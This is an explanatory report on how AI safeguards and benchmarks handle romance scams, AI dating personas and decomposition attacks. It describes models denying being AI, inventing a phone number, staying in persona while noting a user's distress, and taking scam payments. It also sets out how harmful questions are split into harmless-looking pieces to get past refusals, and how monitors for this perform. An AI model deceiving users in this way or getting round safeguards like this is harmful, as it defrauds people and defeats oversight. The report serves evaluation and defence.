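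Indirect questions can also lead a model to invent a human identity without being told to. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire (2026) of F-Secure, a security vendor, had ten recent models play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. One type of simulated buyer would pay only a seller who could be traced. The instructions contained no name or phone number, but Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer, who paid every time. A filter that looked only for denials of being an AI would have missed these made-up numbers.

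### Why single-prompt benchmarks have the same blind spot

Most refusal benchmarks give a model one harmful prompt and score its one reply. Two widely used examples are HarmBench, which covers 510 harmful behaviours, and AILuminate, which has more than 43,000 prompts. These benchmarks include only prompts that a model should refuse. They leave out requests like one for a warm reply to a widower, because almost everyone who asks for that deserves help. A model could therefore refuse every prompt in the benchmark and still write every message in the trust-building stage.

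Several 2026 studies have compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same models. One comes from Cisco, another security vendor, which has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) gave 15 closed models about 2,000 single prompts each, then tried nearly 7,000 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by about 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. A model's single-turn score was therefore a poor guide to its multi-turn score. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have, and they say their comparison is not causal.

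Jain, Hartmann and Li made a more controlled comparison in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They kept the scenarios, models and scoring the same and changed only how many rounds counted. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. But the models under attack had no memory of earlier rounds, so a gradual build-up of trust can't explain the increase. The attackers could learn from each failure, and they had more attempts. Even without learning, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14% of the time.

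Other multi-turn results also vary widely by attack type and model. *APort Vault* (2026), which tests whether AI agents make payments they shouldn't, found a large multi-turn effect only for attacks based on forged receipts. Those attacks succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts, while other types hardly changed. In medical conversations, *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed about equally well at baseline but differed 19-fold under the same multi-turn attacker. These studies support testing whole conversations, but they don't support a standard correction for converting single-turn scores into multi-turn ones.

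Adding turns is also not enough if the test still scores each message separately. The automated judge in *MultiTurnPSB* received only the current message and reply, so it could not directly score a gradual escalation. Most multi-turn attacks are meant to produce a reply or action that is harmful in itself, such as dangerous advice or an unauthorised payment, but the trust-building stage of a scam may never produce one.

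Squire avoided this problem by scoring what happened to the buyer's money. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only 7 of its 120 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none, so a count of refusals would make them look almost equally unsafe. But the buyer paid in advance in 25 conversations with Opus and 78 with Sonnet. Opus usually kept playing the seller but agreed to take payment on delivery, which protected the buyer without a refusal. The same model played both buyer and seller, so these figures also depend on how easily each model falls for the scam.

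## A network of dating apps run on AI personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company had shut down, describes a romance business that used Claude for most of its conversations with users. A studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic labels the case GTG-15001.

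The insiders from scam compounds knew of no model that ran the whole trust-building stage alone. In these apps, Claude held conversations without a human intermediary, and the studio hired people for the few tasks Claude couldn't do.

### How the apps worked

The studio targeted users in the United States, who swiped through a feed that mixed the personas with real people the studio had recruited as gig workers. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins. The studio therefore earned money from the conversations without any persona having to ask users for it.

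ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, found that a group of related dating sites charged users in a similar way. One user, Maria, paid by the click for a relationship that turned out to be fake, and then for two more.

The gig workers took live video calls and followed users back on social media. *RealityTest* found that people who doubt an online match often ask for a video call. A real face on one profile could make the whole app look genuine. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. The tap overrode any automatic reply from Claude, which suggests that Claude sometimes answered on behalf of real people as well. When nobody was available for a call, the apps could show pre-recorded video. The studio's software also invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

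Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or at most about 94 per person on average. Even if that total leaves out the users' own messages, the average would still be lower than the 280 or so in each week-long dialogue that Gressel's team simulated. Many users probably talked to several personas, which would make the typical relationship shorter still. But a small group could have written every day for months without raising the average much, and those people matter most in a study of slow deception. A count of messages for each pair of user and persona would show how large that group was.

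Nobody has published how much the users paid. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, notes that Anthropic gave no figure for losses, did not name the studio and did not report whether anyone had gone to the police. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* discusses the case alongside FBI data showing that romance-scam losses rose 38% in a year to nearly $1 billion. That total is little guide to losses in this case, because users who never learned the truth would have had nothing to report.

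### What Claude received

The most important finding for testing is Anthropic's report that the system prompt "read as an ordinary roleplay or companion deployment" and that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any exchange. Claude replied in persona in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

The studio's prompt did give the personas some odd instructions: never disclose that they were automated, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. These look damning to anyone who knows about the advertising, but an app that openly sells AI companions might give similar instructions because its customers don't want a character who keeps breaking the illusion. Whether an instruction to stay in character deceives users depends on what the app has told them, which Claude couldn't see.

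Still, "ordinary" may be slightly too favorable a description. An instruction never to admit being an AI is a good reason to look at the app, even though it doesn't prove fraud. Anthropic had that instruction on its own servers.

In a small number of the sampled cases, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, the text a model writes before its reply, but stayed in persona. Some of the users in these cases had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. This failure has little to do with the false advertising, since a person in acute distress needs help from an openly artificial companion too. Testers can therefore check for it with dialogue alone, by having simulated users make such disclosures and scoring whether the model steps out of its role. A separate safeguard could also have used the warning in Claude's reasoning, though Anthropic does not report whether any safeguard monitored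 that reasoning.

Anthropic does not state how many exchanges it sampled, how it chose them or which Claude model produced them. The finding is good evidence that a plain companion prompt was enough to get these conversations, but it gives no failure rate that a tester could compare with another model's.

### Where the evidence was

The operation was harmful because people paid to talk with matches they believed were human, while the studio faked signs of interest and hid the truth from anyone who asked. No single company held all the evidence of this.

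| Place | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A denial of being an AI; a user's mention of illness or distress | Whether the app had labelled the persona as AI |
| Conversation | Repeated excuses about video calls; progress through set stages | The advertising and the charges |
| Account | The order to hide automation; many personas with the same instructions; access through resellers | What users had read before they signed up |
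| App store | The promise that profiles were human; a family of near-identical apps | Who or what wrote the messages |
| Payments | Coins bought to keep a chat going; payments sent outside the store | Whether the buyer knew the match was an AI |

The studio hid evidence from the app stores by building an interface that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. It also gave the code in each app different internal names to defeat the checks that link similar apps, and it could switch off the route to outside payment processors during a review. A single inspection before release would have missed most of this, but a researcher who installed an app later and used it for a week would have had a much better chance of finding it.

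Claude's coding sessions may have contained some evidence of the deception, because the studio used Claude to build the apps as well as to run the personas. A request for code that tracks suspicious users is more revealing than a flirtatious message. However, developers can split such work into requests that look harmless, and Anthropic would have had to link the coding accounts to the accounts that ran the personas.

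The account evidence was also scattered, because the studio obtained access through resellers in China and rotated it among many accounts, including a large set of throwaway organisations. Anthropic says it often catches accounts on these networks through its general detection of account abuse. This detection is useful, but it can work without anyone noticing a romance scam. A studio that ran the same apps from a supported country, on one account in its own name, might have lasted longer. An evaluator should therefore record why a safeguard banned an account as well as whether it did.

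### Two earlier operations

Anthropic calls the network a "cousin" of a case it had published a year earlier. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a Telegram bot that the operator marketed to romance scammers. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered several AI models, including Claude, which it advertised as the "high EQ model" (EQ refers to emotional intelligence). Scammers could ask the bot for replies in several languages, suited to different stages of a scam, and for images to improve their profiles.

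The bot helped scammers, who still dealt with their targets themselves. Its operator also stood between the scammers and the AI company. If the operator sent everyone's requests through its own account, a monitor that tracks individual users would have treated thousands of scammers as one customer and mixed together fragments of unrelated relationships. The mixture might itself look suspicious, but the monitor could not easily follow any one scam. The figure of 10,000 counts the bot's users, not the people they deceived, and some of those users may not have chosen Claude.

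The companies that make the scam software the Associated Press found are similar middlemen. C4ADS's *Deceptive By Design* (2026), which came out of the same investigation, reports that such companies built Claude into their software too.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that used AI both to assist human scammers and to play a persona. Its operators bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation alongside automated replies, then handed each target to a "mentor". The mentor demanded payment for a series of "tasks", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit, and each task cost more than the last. After a final round of invented fees,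 the scammers blocked the target.

OpenAI had far clearer evidence of intent than Anthropic had from the dating-app conversations, because these scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. They had it write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take at the end. A few users listed their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A monitor with access to these requests would hardly need to interpret the romantic messages. The receptionist's chats alone would have been much harder to judge, so a test built only from cases with such clear evidence would make safeguards look better than they are.

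Anthropic's figure for scale is probably more reliable than OpenAI's because it counts messages to Anthropic's own model. OpenAI's evidence suggests hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but it comes mainly from what the scammers typed, and OpenAI could not verify it. Workers who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate.

### Which cases become public

AI companies publish only some of the operations they detect. Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse." These three operations therefore show what scammers can do with a commercial model, but not how common such scams are or what share of them the safeguards catch. Anthropic also does not report how it first noticed the dating apps or how long they had been running by April 2026, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took.

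Outsiders start from different evidence and may find different cases. A tip from an independent researcher led Anthropic to the Telegram bot. In *Fauxmantic Overtures*, Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, traced a marketing campaign that used AI-made or AI-enhanced images and videos of fake dating candidates to attract people to 26 dating-themed websites. That investigation covered advertising, which the transcripts in GTG-15001 lacked.

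### When a lawful app produces the same transcript

Suppose a lawful companion app labels every character as AI and, at its customers' request, has the characters talk like human partners. One of its conversations could match one from the studio's apps word for word. Only the companion app's customer knows that the partner is artificial, and this doesn't have to come up in either conversation.

If both kinds of app produce the same transcripts equally often, no classifier can separate them by reading transcripts. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

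odds of deception after reading = odds before reading × P(transcript | deceptive app) / P(transcript | lawful app).

When the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. More training data or a more capable model won't help.

Information about the operator can change how likely a deployment is to be deceptive. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of romantic companion deployments are deceptive, and that 90% of the deceptive ones but only 1% of the lawful ones belong to a service that promises users contact with real people. (A lawful example would be a human dating site with a clearly labelled AI character for practising conversation.) Finding that promise would then raise the chance of deception from 1% to about 48%, which would justify human review but not an automatic ban.

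This information is more valuable because there are so many innocent users. ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* estimates that chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding have roughly 29 million monthly users, not counting Character.AI. A 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 290,000 people. Checking operators takes less work, because a single check of an app's advertising can settle the question for all its users.

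A tester can recreate the problem by giving a safeguard the same dialogues twice, once with proof that the app labels its characters as AI and once with an advertisement that promises real people. If the verdicts are the same, the safeguard isn't using the context. The studio had already deceived app reviewers, so the test should also include operators who lie about their labels. It should also include resellers that conceal which app is sending the requests.

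When the company can't identify the app, protecting users depends on the model's own behaviour. Gausen and colleagues propose a rule that would make the two kinds of transcript differ when a user asks whether the companion is human. A companion could stay in role when asked "Are you my girlfriend?", but would have to tell the truth when asked "Are you a human?". This would do little harm to lawful apps, because their customers choose when to ask, but the studio would have lost many of the users whose suspicions it was tracking.

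Tests of such a rule need to use the companion role. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of responses under neutral instructions, but far less often when playing a professional. For some models, the rate differed by 55 to 69 percentage points between the financial adviser and neurosurgeon roles, so a good score in one role is weak evidence that the same model would be honest when playing someone's girlfriend.

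## Simulated scams with AI agents and AI targets

Researchers can't ethically take real people through a romance scam until they lose money, but software can play the targets instead. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) had AI agents attempt whole romance scams on invented people, to test whether a model could run a scam alone for less than it costs to staff a scam centre. The leading commercial models did not get as far as asking for money, and very small models weren't capable enough. Some mid-sized open models completed the scam, at an estimated saving of more than 90%. Developers of open models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can run it on their own computer, where no AI company can monitor or ban them.

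The commercial models refused even though such models had kept up a false human identity in Gressel's tests in 2025 and in the dating apps in April 2026. The difference probably depends more on how much of the scam the models were shown than on how new they were.

### From a dating site to a bank transfer

The simulation connected a synthetic dating site, social network and webmail service. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), a news account of the study, a run succeeded if the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer that included payment details. Software judged whether each run had succeeded, and human reviewers validated its judgements. The researchers wanted to observe the full sequence without losing runs to bored or suspicious targets, so they programmed the targets to comply.

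The researchers gave 19 models ten runs each. Of the 190 runs, 21 succeeded, all with open models. The overall success rate of 11% means little because it depends on how many small or closed models the researchers included. But since each model had only ten runs, at least three models must have succeeded at least once.

Ten runs are too few to show that any one model is safe. A model that completes the scam a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.75¹⁰). The evidence is stronger for the closed models as a group, since none of them completed the scam in any run.

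All the models had the same prompts and tools, and no jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) were used. The results therefore show what a criminal would get without much effort. Someone who spent a week rewriting the prompt might get further with a closed model, and better tools might help a small model complete the steps it failed.

The success measure also combines willingness with ability. An agent scores zero whether it refuses to write to the target or can't navigate the webmail service. Francis and colleagues attribute the frontier models' results to their safety features and the very small models' results to a lack of capability. An evaluator should distinguish these two causes. Incapacity gives little lasting protection, because next year's small models will probably be more capable.

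### What the saving includes

EconoTimes reports an average cost of about $0.20 for a successful run with an open model, and also an average of about $0.30 per run. The $0.20 covers only the model's output, not the other costs of running a scam. It would be a saving of more than 90% only if a person cost more than $2 for the same work.

Scam-compound insiders had told Gressel's team the opposite, that trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for a model. They were describing an earlier period, and mostly ChatGPT rather than cheap open models. The two comparisons may also use different units. According to records that Koorimannil smuggled out to the Associated Press, he targeted some 50,000 people in one month. If his captors had spent $1,000 on him that month (an invented figure), each target would have cost 2 cents. Most of those people presumably never received a request for money, so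 this isn't comparable with the cost of a completed run, but it shows that which option is cheaper depends on whether one counts the people contacted, the requests sent or the payments received. Koorimannil also used AI software, so a scam boss in 2026 would be comparing an autonomous agent with a worker who already has AI.

The length of the relationship also affects how much money an AI agent saves compared with a human worker. A language model doesn't retain a conversation between replies, so the software around it has to supply the earlier messages each time. If it resends all of them, the model processes about n²/2 messages over a conversation of n messages, while a human worker's time grows only in proportion to n. An agent that costs a tenth as much as a person in a short conversation would then cost the same in a conversation ten times as long. Developers can avoid most of this increase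 by sending summaries, as Gressel's team did, or by using services that charge less for repeated text. The agent may well still cost less over a two-month scam, but a short simulation can't establish that.

Model costs were even lower in the free-furniture scam that Squire simulated. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents for each payment the buyers made. But half of those payments came by the third turn, so this scam had almost no trust-building stage.

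### Why models refused here and complied elsewhere

Newer models refusing more often is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Squire's ten models were current in November 2026 and 61% of their conversations still ended with the buyer paying in advance. Three of the closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, went along with the role in 353 of 360 conversations, although Opus usually let the buyer pay on delivery. Grok 4.7, a closed model released at about the same time, refused in all 120 of its conversations.

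New releases do not always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

A better explanation is which parts of the scam are visible to the model. In *Cheap Date?*, the agent that built the relationship also had to ask for the money. The dating-app personas never had to, and Gressel's disclosure test required the models only to maintain a human identity. Squire's instructions mentioned a payment, but described it as an ordinary delivery fee and never used the word "scam". A model applying the same standards in each case could refuse to send an email with bank details and still flirt for weeks under a companion prompt.

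Two findings support this explanation. Squire checked the seller's messages, and its private reasoning where she could read it, for signs that it had recognised the scam. Among conversations in which the seller played its role, the buyer paid in 48% of those where the seller had recognised the scam and 85% of those where its readable reasoning showed no sign that it had. Differences between models could explain part of this gap, but Sonnet alone also showed one, taking the money in 65 of the 105 conversations where it recognised the scam and in all 11 where it did not.

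*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of request sequences that sought the same information. One version stated a criminal purpose, while the other gave an innocent one, such as preparing a security talk. The prompts were fixed in advance, so a model's replies could not change the later questions. Across 14 models and three kinds of crime, including romance scams, the innocent wording obtained more usable material. In a regression, it multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 17 (2.86 on a log-odds scale). The gap between the most and least helpful models was even larger, at 4.82 on the same scale.

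These models were advising a scammer rather than playing a persona, and most gave little help under either wording. Overall, 88.5% of responses were refusals or gave only generic information. The experiment shows that a stated purpose affects how models respond to fraud requests, but not how much of the gap between *Cheap Date?* and the dating apps this effect explains.

Selection may explain some of this difference. *Cheap Date?* counted every failed run, whereas the dating apps were already a working business when they came to public attention. A studio whose prompt Claude refused could have rewritten it or moved to another model. If each version independently had a 1 in 20 chance of working, a studio that tried 50 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that worked. It could then use that version for thousands of personas. A model can therefore refuse nearly every prompt in a test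 and still produce millions of messages for one persistent customer. Neither study measured how many attempts it takes to find a prompt that works.

Squire thinks the models may also have looked slightly safer than they are because some suspected a test. She found such suspicions in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, mostly with Opus and Kimi K3. In nine of the Opus conversations, the clue was a payment address at example.com, a domain reserved for examples. A synthetic dating site could give similar clues, while the dating apps had real users.

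The existing evidence can therefore rule out model age as the whole explanation and show that wording matters, but it can't separate the effect of wording from that of persistence or a model's suspicion that it is being tested. To help separate them, researchers could use the environment in *Cheap Date?* to give each model two sets of instructions, one that includes the request for money and one that describes an ordinary companion and leaves the request to a human. With 19 models and ten runs for each version, this would take 380 runs and cost about $114 at the study's average of $0.30 per run. Researchers could also run the test on older open models to measure the effect of age, but they couldn't include the Claude version from Gressel's experiment because Anthropic has withdrawn it.

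### How simulated targets differ from people

Most simulated targets are language models playing a character. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes two such systems. SE-VSim gives its victims different personality traits to study which ones make a victim susceptible. Bot Wars gives its victims demographic backgrounds, and its developers checked 3,200 simulated dialogues against 179 hours of human scam-baiting, in which people pretend to fall for a scam to waste the scammer's time. The comparison can therefore show whether a simulated victim talks like someone acting the part, but not whether it trusts or decides like a real victim.

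Squire varied how much reassurance a buyer needed. All four of her buyers wanted the furniture, but one needed only a payment address, while the most guarded wanted proof that the seller was a person who could be found. When the seller cooperated, the most guarded buyer, the only one who ever walked away, paid in 21% of conversations, and the other three paid in 87% to 92%.

These percentages reflect the instructions more than they reflect caution in people. The "cautious" buyer paid most often, usually after an offer to split the fee. The instructions made this outcome nearly certain before the conversation began, because they named a split payment as something that would put this buyer at ease and told the seller to offer one if the buyer hesitated.

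Some simulated buyers also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In conversations where Meta's Muse played both seller and buyer, when the seller broke character to warn that the offer looked like a scam, the buyer sometimes mistook the warning for a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model's instructions. In one conversation the buyer dismissed a clear warning for this reason, the seller went back to its pitch, and the buyer paid.

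The best evidence on whether simulated people give up as real ones do comes from a legal business. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in each of the conversations he sampled, Chen gave a model the real conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on the same scale, from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding to buy. The bias at each point was

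simulated score − real score.

The simulator's average bias was 0.09 for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 for those who did not, so it was nearly right about buyers and too optimistic about everyone else. Among people who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulator rarely generated a purchase that had not happened, but its simulated customers asked about the price where real ones would say "not now" and stop replying.

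Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This cut the average bias to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulator now made the eventual buyers too reluctant. A tester who adds "you may lose interest" to a persona may therefore get the right number of reluctant targets but make the wrong targets reluctant.

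The method probably understates the problem, because it compares only messages that customers sent and so can't measure how often they stopped replying. On the other hand, these customers were dealing with an openly commercial service, and someone who has fallen in love with a persona may be much slower to leave.

Studies of other tasks also find that simulated users are too agreeable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49.0% of messages from users played by GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% from humans, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a similar gap in politeness and finds that simulated users asked questions about twice as often as real ones. Telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the differences between simulated and human results.

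How much a target's agreeableness matters depends on what the test measures. Agreeable targets inflate estimates of a model's ability to deceive, and *Cheap Date?* can't show how many real people would have sent money. They are less of a problem in a test of willingness to deceive, because a compliant target gives the model every chance to refuse. In a test of detection, they could make scams look either harder or easier to detect than they are. A doubtful person asks for a video call or mentions a daughter's warning, and the scammer's excuses give a classifier more evidence. But an agreeable target may let the scammer ask for money sooner, which would make detection look faster than it would be in practice.

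Researchers do not yet know whether simulated targets come to trust a partner as people do. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), in which models play both sides of a scam, notes that its results apply mainly to short and medium-length conversations. Gressel's week-long experiment could provide a comparison, because its volunteers rated their trust at the end. If the volunteers agreed to this use of their data, researchers could give a simulator the first days of each chat and check whether its later messages and trust ratings matched the volunteer's.

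### What developers test themselves

AI developers also use simulated conversations to test their models before release. Anthropic describes its multi-turn safety tests as extended conversations that try to draw out concerning behaviour through gradual escalation, reframing and changes of context. Its policy experts read transcripts of the tests on Claude Opus 4.7, including a romance scam that began with a legitimate-looking approach and then escalated. They concluded that the model could generally tell when a user's requests were moving towards harm, even if each request looked reasonable on its own.

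In the tests Anthropic describes, the user is the harmful party. Those tests cover a scammer who asks a chatbot for help, but in the dating apps the user was being deceived by the operator who wrote the system prompt. A model could reliably spot a user who escalates and still fail to notice that its own instructions are the problem. Testing for this requires an innocent simulated user and a deceptive operator.

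Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with changing threats. This makes the tests more relevant, but a change in score between releases reflects both the new questions and the new model, unless the developer also runs the new tests on the old model. The Claude Opus 4.8 system card has separate sections for multi-turn requests, child safety and influence campaigns run by agents, so a single safety score for slow deception would have to combine several tests.

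OpenAI has used a test called MakeMePay and reported the results in system cards, including the one for its o1 model in December 2024. As Squire describes it, one model is told to act as a successful con artist and tries to get money from another model, which has been told it just received $100. The score is how often the other model pays and how much. The test measures how persuasive the first model is more than how willing it is to run a scam, and how readily a model gives up an imaginary windfall is weak evidence of how people treat their savings.

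| Test | Role of the tested model | Other party | Length | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap Date?* | Scammer | Targets programmed to comply | One run across three services | An email asking for a bank transfer |
| Squire | Seller | The same model as one of four buyers | Up to 12 turns | Whether the buyer pays in advance |
| Mai and colleagues | Adviser to a criminal | A fixed script | 12 prompts | Usable material and information, each rated 1 to 6 |
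| Anthropic | Assistant | A Claude model playing the user (Opus 5) | One extended conversation | Appropriate behaviour throughout (Opus 5) |
| MakeMePay | Con artist | A model with $100 | One conversation | How often the other model pays, and how much |

The last four tests each take place within one session, so they can't show whether a model that declines a scammer's request would grant it in a new session if the scammer left out the part that gave the scam away.

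## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

When a model refuses a request, the user can open a new session and ask for one piece of the job at a time. If every piece looks harmless, the model may supply them all, and the user can put the answers together elsewhere. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb.

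A test that scores one reply at a time can't measure the harm from a split task, because no single reply is harmful. An evaluator has to score what the attacker ends up with and work out how much of it came from the model with safeguards.

### The first experiments

Two papers from mid-2024 tested the idea in experiments. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied attackers who use more than one model. A leading commercial model is capable but refuses harmful requests, while a small open model complies but often lacks the skill. The researchers gave the difficult, innocent part of each task to the commercial model and the easy, harmful part to the open one. When the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone.

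That pair showed the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another open model, succeeded 24% of the time on its own and 50% with help from Opus. The gain from adding a guarded model therefore depends on what the attacker already has.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, asked instead how much an attacker learns. Their opening example is a person who wants to scam the elderly and gets there through innocent-sounding questions. In their experiments, a small model played the attacker and answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. They recorded its confidence in the right answer before it questioned the guarded model (p₀) and afterwards (p₁), and calculated

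leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Multiplying the logarithm by p₁ gives a rise from 10% to 90% a higher score (1.98, using natural logarithms) than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% (0.02). The logarithm alone would score them equally, because both rises are ninefold.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that limits leakage makes the model less useful. For example, a company could withhold some answers at random, but an honest person asking the same question would lose the answer just as often.

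Glukhov's team took its questions from WMDP, a public set of questions about knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions when asked directly. Glukhov's team had partly addressed this problem by choosing questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged and putting that filter in front of the model. But if the model itself answers freely, the test gives little evidence about whether splitting a task defeats the model's own refusals.

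### Building harder questions

Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to fill this gap. A stateful defence is a safeguard that takes a user's earlier requests into account. They first posted the work in June 2025 and later revised it to include newer models. Its central measure is misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate with the guarded model − success rate with the weak model alone.

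The measure works only with questions that meet three conditions. Each question must be too hard for weak models, or an attacker wouldn't need the guarded model. Safe models must refuse it, or an attacker would have no reason to split it up. And a capable model that doesn't refuse must be able to answer it, or an attack might fail just because the question was impossible.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, and then filtered the results.

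| Step | Biology questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 |
| Three capable models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained Claude model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

An appendix describes three rounds of writing that add up to 7,500 candidates, not 4,800. The discrepancy doesn't affect the attack results, but it means the share of candidates that survived could be 0.7% rather than 1%. The researchers also produced 15 cybersecurity questions. Splitting helped less on these, partly because models refused fewer of them in the first place.

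The researchers treated agreement between the three capable models as a sign that an answer was correct. No biologist set the answer key, so an error that all three models shared would count as the right answer.

### What the attack added

When the researchers put the 50 questions to GPT-5 directly, it answered 1.3% correctly. A decomposition attack, in which the small open model Qwen2.5-7B split each question and combined the replies, raised the score to 45.3%, and an improved version raised it to 50.6%. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. These figures show that a model could refuse nearly every harmful question asked directly and still be useful to an attacker. They don't show how current models behave, because OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.

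The uplift is roughly 20 to 26 percentage points, which is smaller than the jump from 1.3% to 50.6%. The formula subtracts the weak model's score, which was close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. GPT-5 scored only 1.3% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. With only 50 questions, the attack's success rate on similar questions could be as much as 14 points higher or lower than the measured rate.

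GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the pieces and refused the rest, so many of them did not pass as harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. The attack still worked because the answers the models gave were often enough to complete the harmful task. A company could treat a run of refusals on one account as a warning sign.

Splitting made less difference for models that refused less. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77.7% when asked directly and about 82% under decomposition.

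The choice of weak model matters even more. A further experiment used much stronger open models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with help from GPT-5, although help from Gemini 2.5 added 12 points. Qwen2.5-72B gained 10 points from GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37, but it had refused many questions when working alone, and an attacker can remove refusals from an open model with modest retraining.

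Because of how the researchers filtered the questions, the uplift over the best open models was likely to be small. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, two of the three models that set the answer key, are open, so anyone who downloads them already has a model that can answer most of the benchmark. The large uplift over Qwen2.5-7B applies only to an attacker who can't run a better model.

### Detecting the pieces

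Brown and colleagues also tested whether a safeguard could recognise the attack. They split the refused questions from their benchmark and ordinary WMDP questions into smaller requests in the same way, then measured how well Llama Guard 3 told the two groups of requests apart. Both groups deal with sensitive subjects, so the requests from the ordinary questions are close to matched benign controls, and are much harder to tell from an attack than requests about an everyday topic such as cooking would be.

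The researchers report the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of harmful requests a detector catches against the share of innocent ones it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on the split-up requests, only a little better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Retraining it on a fifth of the test material raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. A company would rarely have training examples that match the next attack so closely.

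They then turned from monitoring single requests to monitoring users. The simplest user-level monitor gives a model the account's most recent requests, up to about 100, because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Suppose 10 of a user's 400 requests are harmful and fall at random points in the history. The last 100 requests will contain an average of 100 × 10/400 = 2.5 harmful ones. If all 10 were among the first 300, the last 100 will contain none.

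The researchers instead keep a buffer of each user's most suspicious requests. The retrained Llama Guard scores each request separately, and the buffer holds the 30 with the highest scores, however old they are. A model then reads those 30 together and classifies the user as an attacker or not. When that model was Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single requests to 0.86 for classifying users. When it was the much smaller Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depended heavily on the model's ability to connect the requests.

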